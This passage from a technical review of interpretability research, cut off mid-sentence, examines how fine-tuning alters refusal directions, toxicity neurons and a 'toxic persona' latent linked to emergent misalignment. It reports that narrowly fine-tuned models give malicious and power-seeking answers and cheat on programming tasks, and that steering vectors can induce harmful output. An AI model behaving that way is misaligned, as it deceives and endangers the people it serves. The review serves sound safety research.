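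The same experiments show that information about harmfulness remained available. In three of the models, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97 in the late layers, even though the models complied with 97% to 98% of the requests in one harmful-code benchmark. But Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each checkpoint, and a new probe can detect the signal even if its direction has changed. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the old direction still separates harmful from harmless requests.

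The two groups can remain separable along the old direction even after the difference between their means rotates. If that difference keeps its length and rotates by an angle θ, the gap along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ. The table shows the resulting AUC, assuming normally distributed scores, equal noise in every direction, and an original gap of four standard deviations.

| Rotation | Gap left along the old direction | AUC of the old direction |
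|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.998 |
| 20.4° | 94% | 0.996 |
| 54.4° | 58% | 0.95 |
| 72° | 31% | 0.81 |

At the average rotation, the old direction would still detect harm well, but the later layers would receive a little over half the signal. That reduction could be enough to prevent refusal without any change in those layers. The AUC would fall further if the original gap were smaller.

However, the angle alone doesn't determine how much signal is left. If fine-tuning kept the old difference and added a perpendicular one 1.4 times as long, the direction would also rotate by 54.4°, but the gap along the old direction would not shrink. Projecting the fine-tuned models' activations onto the original direction would distinguish these cases.

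Zhao and colleagues' two token positions suggest another explanation. Tian and colleagues trained their probes on the last prompt token. If their directions come from there too, the original direction probably includes a large refusal component, because the original model refused many of the harmful requests. Once the model stops refusing, that component disappears and the difference in means rotates towards whatever else distinguishes the prompts. Losing a refusal component 1.4 times as long as the rest of the direction would be enough to rotate it by 54.4°. This could happen without any change in the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token.

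Tian and colleagues' evidence for a second kind of internal damage is less convincing. They selected thousands of neurons that responded to harmful requests in the original models, and found that 43.7% to 55.2% of them were less active after harmful fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had raised or lowered each neuron's activity at random, about half would have become less active.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) describe refusal with a "cone", the set of all combinations of a few directions with non-negative weights. They fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B chat model on a very small set of harmful examples. As training went on, activations for harmful prompts projected less onto the original refusal directions, and the directions computed from the fine-tuned model moved away from the original ones. Both changes tracked the rise in successful attacks.

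These results concern refusal directions, so they don't contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding about harmfulness. But they make it harder to argue, as Guo and colleagues do, that refusal is merely outweighed by compliance, because in *RefusalGuard* harmful prompts put less signal on the refusal directions to begin with. Perhaps the harmfulness signal survives at the instruction but no longer reaches the refusal directions. The same fine-tuning could then have removed an effect of the harmfulness direction without changing what it responds to, and changed what the refusal directions respond to without changing what they do.

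Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also tested whether protecting the geometry also protects refusal, by penalising changes along the refusal directions during training. Attacks on the Llama model succeeded 69% to 75% of the time after standard fine-tuning, and at most 2% of the time with the penalty. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty may also have made the model learn less overall. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 67% with the penalty and 76% without it.

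### Mild and heavy damage

The evidence for a preserved signal is strongest where fine-tuning was light or used ordinary data, and the large rotations come from training on harmful examples. Light training might break only the link to refusal while heavy training damages the representation itself, but nobody has yet tested this by increasing the amount of training in one model and measuring a fixed harmfulness direction throughout. *RefusalGuard* also found changes in the refusal geometry after very little harmful training, so the content of the examples may matter more than their number.

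After Tian and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with about 95% of harmful coding requests, but they fully refused 59% of safe requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 4% in the original models. Zhang and colleagues attribute lost refusals to a general increase in compliance, which can't explain both changes because it should make a model refuse less of everything. The models could still refuse, but their refusals depended much less on whether a request was harmful.

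Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, found that the same training can affect models very differently. They fine-tuned three guard models, which are built to detect unsafe requests to other systems, on the same 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. They measured the separation between the harmful and harmless groups by dividing the distance between the group means by the spread within the groups.

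After fine-tuning, WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, while its separation score went from 0.97 to 1.01. This is the pattern expected when fine-tuning preserves the harmfulness signal but removes its effect on refusals. In LlamaGuard-3, separation fell from 0.62 to 0.47. In Granite Guardian, refusals fell from 85% to 0% and separation fell to zero. All of Granite Guardian's answers were off-topic or incoherent, so its missing refusals are part of a general breakdown rather than a shift to compliance.

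The behavioural figures come from only 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. The separation score uses the group means at each checkpoint, so, like a retrained probe, it can't detect a rotation. Still, all three models received the same training data, and only one kept its separation. The number of training examples is therefore a poor guide to whether damage is mild or heavy. Measuring general ability and coherence at each checkpoint would be a better guide.

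## Toxicity neurons that keep their effect but fire less after preference training

In the previous case, fine-tuned models still seemed to recognise harm, but the signal no longer led to refusal. Training can also do the reverse, leaving a feature's effect in place while changing how often it is active. The main evidence for this comes from single neurons involved in toxic language. A neuron has one set of weights that determines when it fires and another that determines its effect, so it looks like an ideal place to see one change without the other.

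### Key and value vectors

Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's residual stream separately. In GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, each MLP has 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a *key vector* kᵢ and a *value vector* vᵢ, both of the same length as the stream x. Its activation is

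mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

where σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into values near zero. The MLP then adds mᵢvᵢ to the stream for every neuron. The key vector sets which streams make the neuron fire, and the value vector sets what it writes.

The logit lens shows which tokens a value vector promotes. If e is the output matrix's row for a token, the neuron directly adds mᵢ(e·vᵢ) to that token's score. For example, if mᵢ is 2 and e·vᵢ is 0.5, the score rises by 1, so the token becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to tokens the neuron doesn't affect.

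As with any direction, though, earlier layers also affect what activates a neuron, and later layers also affect what it does to the output. Training can therefore change which inputs activate a neuron without changing its key vector, and change its effect on the output without changing its value vector.

### How preference training quietened the neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave the first account of such a change. They trained a linear probe on GPT-2 medium's last-layer activations that separated toxic from non-toxic online comments with 94% accuracy. They picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. The examples they list promote swear words, insults and sexual terms.

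To check that these vectors contribute to toxic output, the researchers subtracted the most toxic one from the last layer while the model wrote. An automated detector scored the continuations of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of continuations, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋, it minimises

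loss = −log s(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, s is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

The preferred continuations were GPT-2's ordinary completions of Wikipedia sentences. Lee and colleagues made the rejected ones by using their probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity. The training data thus targeted the same direction they had used to find the toxic neurons, so if DPO ever works mainly through such neurons, it should do so here.

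Training on these pairs cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The toxic neurons fired less, even though every parameter, including their key and value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues compared the streams before and after training at layer 19, which contains the most toxic neuron. The stream had shifted in a consistent direction, away from the region where that neuron fires. They traced the shift to small changes in the value vectors of many earlier neurons. Those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the stream. In GPT-2, σ gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, so a change in their value vectors shifts the stream the opposite way.

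Each neuron contributes almost nothing to the shift, but there are nearly 78,000 MLP neurons before layer 19. If each moved the residual stream by 0.0001 units in the same direction, the total shift would be about 7.8 units.

In Llama 2 7B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138 and the toxic neurons fired less, but Lee and colleagues did not find the same pattern of shifts in earlier value vectors. A Llama neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate, and both were smaller after training. This shows where the drop occurs but not why, because the weights that compute the two numbers had barely changed.

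*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found a similar drop in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters. Of the 100 neurons best aligned with a toxicity probe, 36 were active while the original model continued toxic prompts. After DPO on English pairs alone, these neurons' average activations were lower in all 17 languages tested. Artificially lowering the 36 activations in the original model cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032, so these neurons can control toxicity. This doesn't show how much of DPO's effect comes from lowering their activations, because the artificial reduction could be larger than the one training produced.

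### What the drop in activity measures

A neuron can fire less on toxic prompts on average and still distinguish toxic from harmless text equally well. A shift shared by all inputs, like the one in the harmfulness scores after fine-tuning, would lower k·x in this way. Lee and colleagues reported average activity on prompts that provoke toxicity, which can't show whether the neurons shifted on all inputs or stopped distinguishing the two kinds of text.

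The text may also have differed between the models. The researchers measured the neurons while generating 20 tokens after each prompt. If each model processed its own continuation, the trained model's text was less toxic, and neurons that respond to toxic language would fire less for that reason alone. The consistent shift between streams from the same prompts makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but running both models on identical text would remove the doubt.

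Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training with DPO. One model generated the reply and both then processed it, so any difference in activity came from the models rather than the text.

### How much of the reduction the neurons explain

Even if the toxic neurons do fire less, that could be a minor part of what DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* using activation patching in four models. Lee co-authored the paper, which corrects his earlier account. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons best aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works by making these neurons fire less, the patched model should produce about as little toxic text as the DPO-trained one.

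The table gives the results from the 2025 revision. The scores come from a different toxicity detector than the one Lee and colleagues used, so the GPT-2 figures differ slightly from theirs.

| Model | Original toxicity | 256 neurons patched | After DPO | Share of reduction reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.14% |
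| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.47% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The share of the toxicity reduction that the toxic neurons explain is highest in GPT-2 medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues proposed the account, and close to zero in Llama and Gemma. Patching only the neurons that recognisably promote toxic tokens reproduced even less of the reduction. The 59 such neurons in GPT-2 accounted for 19.7% of it, and the three in Gemma for 0.41%.

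These neurons still matter more than most, but there are too few of them to explain much of the change. In Llama, the 256 neurons are about 0.06% of the total and account for 3.14% of the reduction, more than 50 times their proportional share.

The percentages depend on the method. An earlier version of the analysis, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons firing less. That figure measures the drop in the neurons' output along the probe, while the later figures measure how toxic the text was.

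Patching with averages can also distort the share. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and training lowers the 5 to 4. Its average after training is 0.08. Fixing the neuron at 0.08 removes nearly all of its response to the 2%, although training removed only a fifth of that response. The patch would exaggerate the share for neurons like this, but it could understate it for others, because it also removes any change training made to when they fire.

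### Small shifts in four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues found the rest of the reduction in small changes across the whole network. A neuron contributes m(v·t) along the toxicity direction t. That contribution falls if a neuron whose value vector points towards toxicity becomes less active, or if one whose value vector points away from it becomes more active. In either case the activation may start out positive or slightly negative, which gives four groups:

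| Value vector | Original activation | Change that lowers toxicity | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | negative | becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | negative | moves towards zero or above | 50.9% | 25.5% |

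The shares are of all neurons whose contribution along the toxicity direction fell. Lee and colleagues' account covers only neurons in the first row.

When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups, toxicity fell to 0.139 in GPT-2 and 0.138 in Mistral, well below the level after DPO. In Gemma and Llama it fell to 0.260 and 0.278, slightly above that level. The patched models can be less toxic than the trained ones because the four groups leave out every neuron whose contribution rose. Contributions fell in 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose in the rest, and DPO's net effect is the small difference between these two large, opposite changes.

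However, the four groups are weaker evidence of a mechanism than they may seem. Yang and colleagues chose neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, so it is unsurprising that patching them makes the text less toxic. The groups also contain more than half of all MLP neurons. Random changes in activation would also lower the contribution of about half the neurons, and one could sort those neurons into the same four groups. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.004) between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its value vector matched the probe, and describe the shifts as largely random.

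The share of the reduction attributed to any one group also depends on which other groups have already changed. In Mistral, patching all of the first group reproduced under 2% of the reduction, much less than patching 256 neurons chosen for their alignment with the probe. Adding the fourth group brought the total to 63%.

A separate experiment is better evidence that small, widespread shifts are enough to reduce toxicity. Without using any activations from the trained models, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, each in the direction that would lower toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia continuations less well. DPO itself may reduce toxicity in a less orderly way.

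### Neurons or directions

So Lee and colleagues' observation can be true and still explain little of the behaviour. Whether a case looks like a divergence depends partly on whether one compares single neurons or the whole toxicity direction. A single toxic neuron keeps nearly the same weights but fires less. For the direction, the relevant quantity is the sum of what every neuron writes along it, and most of the change in that sum comes from neurons that nobody would pick out as toxic.

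Chen and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how much their activations changed during safety training, regardless of what the neurons write to the residual stream. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total), token by token, from the safety-trained model into the model from before that training. This recovered over 90% of the safety gain, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The top neurons' value vectors did not promote tokens related to safety, so a search for neurons with recognisable content would have missed them.

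Dividing a neuron into two sides is also ambiguous under Chen and colleagues' training method, which multiplies each activation m by a learned factor f and leaves the key and value vectors fixed. The neuron then writes f·m·v, where v is its value vector. If f is 0.5, we could say that the neuron fires half as strongly, or that it fires as before and its value vector is half as long. Both descriptions add the same vector to the stream, so the projection onto a direction in the stream doesn't depend on which one we choose.

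Toxicity may not correspond to a single direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues also tried three separate directions for strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these and away from it along another. After DPO, a similar proportion of neurons contributed less along one direction and more along another, so the four groups are defined only relative to a single probe.

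### Whether the output effect stayed the same

Training barely changed GPT-2's output matrix, so a toxic neuron with an unchanged value vector still adds about the same amount directly to the scores of toxic tokens when it fires at a given strength. But its total effect on the output could still have changed, because the most toxic neurons are in layers 12 to 19 of a 24-layer model, and later layers also process their output.

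The weights in those later layers also kept cosines above 0.99, but that isn't enough to show that the layers respond as before. Lee and colleagues attribute the large shift in the residual stream to tiny weight changes that add up in the earlier layers. Tiny changes in the later layers could also add up, and weaken or reverse the response to what a toxic neuron writes.

Even with every later weight fixed, a neuron's effect could change if training strengthened a competitor, as in the earlier toy model. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to a swear word's score, and the swear word competes with only one other word. The neuron raises the swear word's probability from 27% to 73% if the word starts 1 point behind, but only from 0.7% to 4.7% if it starts 5 points behind.

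Lee and colleagues tested the trained models directly by reactivating toxic neurons, which brought the old behaviour back fully in GPT-2 but only partly in Llama 2. In GPT-2, the later layers evidently still turn these neurons' output into toxic text. This is compatible with the finding that quietening such neurons explains only about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity, because neurons pushed hard enough can make up for changes elsewhere. For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the neurons have as much effect at a given activation as before training. The partial recovery in Llama 2 could mean that its later layers respond less to these neurons, or that most of the reduction there never depended on them.

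Yang and colleagues' patching can't settle this because they put the new activations into the original model, which still had the old later layers. Copying the toxic neurons' original activations into the trained model, token by token on the same text, would be more informative because it would show what the neurons do there at their old strength. If this raised the scores of toxic tokens as much as the new activations lower them in the original model, we could say that training changed when these neurons fire but not their effect.

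## A misaligned-persona feature that becomes active on ordinary prompts

Preference training made toxicity neurons fire less while hardly changing their weights. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice, by contrast, seems to make one of its features more active. The feature used to activate mainly on the words of villains. After fine-tuning, it activates more strongly on everyday questions, and the model's answers turn malicious.

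### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from the lost refusals described earlier, where a model only becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests.

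In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. The copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

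Their misalignment score is the share of answers to 44 fixed prompts that a language-model judge rates as malicious, illegal or unethical. The prompts range from "hey I feel bored" to questions about ruling the world. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that such scores can change substantially with a different judge or threshold, even when the answers are the same.

### Finding the toxic-persona latent

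Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of 2.1 million numbers and keeps only the 64 largest. A decoder then rebuilds h from those:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the activity of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Only 64 latents can be active on any token, so training favours latents that stand for things that recur in text.

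The autoencoder was trained on the GPT-4o base model's middle-layer activations on pretraining documents, and was then applied to the chat model and its fine-tuned copies. The same latent can therefore be measured at every checkpoint, which avoids the problem of retrained probes.

They measured each latent's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by the increase, averaged over the insecure-code model and the eight models trained on obviously wrong advice. They then steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adjusting the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, ranked tenth by increase in activity.

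### What activates the latent

In pretraining text, the latent is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives examples from wartime airmen joking about attacks on civilians, a scheming character in fan fiction, and a man boasting about how he seduces women. The latent is often most active on words that don't themselves reveal the character, so it seems to track who is speaking over a whole passage.

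In chat logs, the misaligned-persona latent is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, particularly those designed to make the model take on another persona. So the latent already responded to text that called for an unpleasant persona before the bad-advice training.

After that training, the feature's average activity on the 44 prompts rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, across all nine domains. No increase was larger than about 0.35 in the autoencoder's own units. A single prompt was enough to tell the two groups of models apart. Every model received the same prompts, so differences in the models' own replies cannot explain the increase, as they might have for the toxicity neurons. The models trained on correct advice also show that not all fine-tuning raises the activity as much.

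The 44 prompts are ordinary in that few ask for anything harmful, but Betley and colleagues chose them because they give a model the opportunity to misbehave. Wang and colleagues also measured the latents on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, where the toxic-persona latent had the 58th largest increase out of 2.1 million. They do not report its activity on prompts that give a model no opportunity to misbehave, such as requests to translate a sentence.

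The latent's activity can rise without any visible change in behaviour. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent was already more active, but the misalignment score was zero. The score began to rise at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Similarly, a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero, although the latent was more active than in a version that had not. These results fit the toy model, in which the signal has to pass a threshold before it changes the answer.

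Retraining the insecure-code model on about 140 examples of correct health advice lowered its misalignment score to 0.5%, but the latent's activity did not return to its original level. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such quick reversals. In its experiments, realignment also seemed almost immediate at first, but how fast it seemed depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

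### What steering does

Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o raised its misalignment score from 0% to 57%, about as high as in the models trained on bad advice. The table also gives the results for two kinds of misbehaviour.

| Measure | Original GPT-4o | Original with the latent added | Eight bad-advice models | Insecure-code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0% | 57% | 56–71% | 20% |
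| Power-seeking | 0% | 68% | 59–79% | 33% |
| Illegal recommendations | 0% | 54% | 83–96% | 14% |

The steered model only partly matches the bad-advice models. It recommended illegal actions much less often than they did, and steering did not make it more likely to get facts wrong. It tended to write like a comically evil character, and OpenAI notes that its answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly. So fine-tuning must change more than this one latent.

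Wang and colleagues instead subtracted the direction in the misaligned models. This almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but much of it remained in the model trained on bad legal advice.

Another experiment helps explain why training would make the latent more active. Wang and colleagues added its direction to the original model and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. The predictions improved for every set of wrong advice and got worse for almost every set of correct advice. The original model could therefore already turn this signal into bad advice. Training on wrong advice can easily reduce its error by strengthening the signal, which also produces the rest of the persona's behaviour.

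### Whether the change is one-sided

If the latent has the same effect in both models but more inputs activate it after fine-tuning, its input selectivity has changed while its output effect has stayed the same. Wang and colleagues report about half of the measurements needed to show this:

| Measurement | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on the 44 prompts | reported | reported |
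| Activity on villains' quotes and persona jailbreaks | reported | not reported |
| Effect of adding the direction | reported | not reported |
| Effect of subtracting the direction | not reported | reported |

The missing measurements on villains' quotes matter because two changes could explain the increase on ordinary prompts. Suppose villains' quotes have a projection of 5, ordinary prompts have a projection of 0, and the latent is active above 1. Training might add 2 to both projections, giving 7 and 2. The latent is now active on both, but the gap is still 5 and the AUC is unchanged. Or training might raise ordinary prompts to 4 and leave the quotes at 5, so that the latent barely distinguishes them.

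Both changes alter which inputs strongly activate the latent, and both give later layers a signal on ordinary prompts that they did not receive before. But only the second makes the latent worse at detecting villains. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for the first. It found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in fairly similar directions on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts, which suggests that much of the shift is common to many inputs. However, it compared whole activation vectors rather than projections on a persona latent.

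If the latent represents "a bad character is speaking", fine-tuning may have changed which character the model takes the assistant to be, and the latent may reflect that change. On this reading, the latent keeps its meaning even though different raw inputs now activate it. Wang and colleagues saw something like this change of character in the reasoning model o3-mini. After they rewarded it for wrong answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" where the original model would refer to itself as ChatGPT.

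Whether training changed the feature's effect on the model's output is less certain than the steering results suggest, because no experiment makes the same change to both models. Filling in the table would not be enough, because subtracting the direction from the original model can't lower a misalignment score of zero, and adding it to the bad-advice models leaves limited room for them to get worse. A fairer comparison would add the direction at several strengths in both models and measure the change in log-probability of fixed aligned and misaligned answers.

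Even if the components that read the toxic-persona latent are unchanged, its effect could be larger after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also weakens signals that protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the latents that became less active after fine-tuning. The one with the largest decrease is normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply, and it promotes clear, practical advice. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the answers incoherent. Many of the latents that best restored aligned behaviour did little harm when subtracted from the original model.

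Wang and colleagues also kept only latents that caused misalignment in the *original* model, so they would have discarded any that gained this effect during fine-tuning. The toxic-persona latent shows that a feature can become more active while keeping an effect it already had, but we can't tell from this search whether that is typical.

Other latents can do this too. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the latents whose activity changes most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. They estimated how much each latent contributed to the misaligned answers of a model trained on bad health advice. To do this, they multiplied how far the latent's projection is above its usual level by how strongly a small change in that projection would affect the probability of the answer.

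The 100 latents chosen this way included more that could steer misalignment than the 100 whose activity had changed most. Many in the first group had effects outside the range of randomly chosen latents. The strongest latent in either group was a "provocative" one that responds to heated political argument. Adding it to a separate, aligned model increased misalignment by 53%.

Most likely, the toxic-persona latent already had its effect before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it active on more inputs. There is less evidence that its effect stayed the same size.

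### Directions found in other ways

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a similar direction without an autoencoder. As Wang and colleagues describe the work, Soligo's team subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned.

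The backward transfer succeeded, so the direction probably already had this effect on outputs before fine-tuning. The ablations suggest that differently trained models rely on a common direction. But the vector comes from a model that was already misaligned, and the steering and ablation results do not show which inputs activated the direction before fine-tuning.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed a direction, or persona vector, for each of several traits, such as evil and sycophancy. They did this by comparing a chat model's activations when its instructions encouraged the trait with its activations when they discouraged it. They then fine-tuned the model on various datasets and measured how far its activations moved along each vector. Models whose activations moved further expressed the trait more strongly, and steering against the vector after fine-tuning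 reduced the trait.

The vector existed before the fine-tuning, so a shift along it shows a change on the input side. The model now produces more of a signal it could already produce when instructed to. As with the toxic-persona latent, we can't tell from an average shift whether the direction still separates the inputs that used to activate it from those that didn't. Showing that the vector's effect stayed constant would again require adding it to both models at the same strengths.

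### Vectors built from the change itself

A different approach is to subtract one checkpoint's activations from another's. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned several chat models on insecure code and ran each original and fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 coding requests. At each layer, they computed

v = mean of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

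and added a multiple of v to the original model. In Qwen3.5-27B, they did this at four of the 64 layers, while the model read the prompt and wrote its first three tokens. With v multiplied by three, the model gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The original model gave none and the fine-tuned one 19.8%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

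Because v is built from the change that fine-tuning produced, an increase along v does not show that fine-tuning activated an old "misaligned" feature, or that v is that feature. On the prompts used to compute v, the average projection along it must rise by exactly the length of v, whatever fine-tuning did. An increase along a persona vector or an autoencoder latent that existed before fine-tuning is not guaranteed in this way.

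The steering result implies that the original model's later layers could already turn v into harmful answers. But the original model may never have produced a signal like v on any text. In that case no older feature persisted, and fine-tuning created a new input that the later layers happened to respond to. The vector could also be a mixture of an old feature and several new changes, only some of which affect the answers.

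The steered model also behaves differently from the fine-tuned one. Cao and colleagues varied the strength of the steering and found that adding v at its natural size produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of the requests. The rate rose to 37.4% at 2.5 times that size, fell to 12.8% at three times (lower than in their main experiment), and was zero at five times, where almost every answer was incoherent. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning did not raise the rate (2.2% before and 0.6% after). Adding three times the difference raised it to 20.5%, so exaggerating the change can have effects that the change itself did not have.

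Their tests also measure something different from Wang and colleagues'. StrongREJECT and the other benchmark consist of harmful requests, so a model can score high just by no longer refusing. Malicious answers to innocent questions would be better evidence of emergent misalignment.

Difference vectors would be more useful here if researchers compared them with features found before fine-tuning. They could run the original model on villains' quotes, persona jailbreaks and ordinary questions, and project its activations onto the difference vector v. If the quotes and jailbreaks already scored higher than the ordinary questions, that would be evidence that fine-tuning had moved the model along a direction it already used for bad characters.

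## How the cases compare and how common such changes are

Refusal has two rows in this table because the change from base to chat model and the changes between later checkpoints look different.

| Case | Source of the direction | Input side | Output side | Likely place of the change | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, after distillation | Text just before backtracks, in both models | Probably similar, on indirect evidence | Gains control of backtracking | Readers, or later steps that write "Wait" | Projections at the same labelled positions in both models |
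| Test detection, after training a habit | 16 prompt pairs in the original model | Assumed constant | Gains or strengthens control of the habit | Readers | Steering in the original model, projections in the trained one |
| Refusal, base to chat | Harmful minus harmless prompts, in each model | Chat direction separates the prompts in both | Chat direction works in some base models too | Stronger writers, readers uncertain | Both directions at many strengths in both models |
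| Refusal, later OLMo 2 checkpoints | Harmful minus harmless prompts, at each checkpoint | Direction barely moves | Ablation has a larger effect | Readers, or fewer alternative routes to refusal | Projections on one fixed direction |
| Harmfulness, after fine-tuning | Original chat model | Largely intact after light training | No longer leads to refusal | The link to refusal, or stronger compliance | Original direction added to the fine-tuned model |
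| Toxicity neurons, after preference training | Neurons aligned with a toxicity probe | Less active, selectivity unknown | Kept in GPT-2, partly in Llama 2 | Writers in earlier layers | Old activations copied into the trained model |
| Misaligned persona, after bad advice | Dictionary latent from the base model | More active on ordinary prompts | Present before training, later size unknown | Writers, plus weaker protective signals | Equal steering in both models |

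No study used for the table measured both what a fixed direction responds to and what it does at both checkpoints. Du and colleagues came closest with truthfulness, which is not in the table because neither changed.

### Selection in the published cases

That omission shows why the table is a poor sample. Researchers tend to write about a feature when training changes it in a surprising way, and they rarely devote a paper to a direction that behaves the same before and after training.

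Selection also happens within each study. Wang and colleagues kept ten of 2.1 million latents, and Lee and colleagues picked 128 of the roughly 98,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium. Such searches are good at finding striking cases, but the share of features that pass mostly depends on the search criteria.

Several of the training runs are unusual too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data. Some had emergent misalignment, and others had learned false facts from invented documents, the technique used to train the type-hint and section-sign models. The researchers ran each model and its original on random web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data, even in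 reply to unrelated prompts.

Narrow training therefore leaves a fairly constant shift in the activations, whatever the input. This fits the suggestion that the misaligned-persona latent became more active on all prompts alike. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the effect. The paper warns that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly, such as by chat tuning, so the changes in the test-detection and persona cases may be larger or simpler than usual.

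### One dictionary for two checkpoints

To find out how common such changes are, researchers need to examine features that nobody picked for their behaviour. They can do this with the *crosscoder*, which Troitskii and colleagues used on the backtracking models and which learns one dictionary for two or more models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and used it to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version.

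Both checkpoints, A and B, process the same text. The crosscoder's encoder combines their activations into a single list of latent activities z, and its decoder rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with separate vectors:

hᴬ ≈ cᴬ + z₁d₁ᴬ + z₂d₂ᴬ + …

hᴮ ≈ cᴮ + z₁d₁ᴮ + z₂d₂ᴮ + …

Here cᴬ and cᴮ are constants. Training minimises the squared error of both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the activities sparse:

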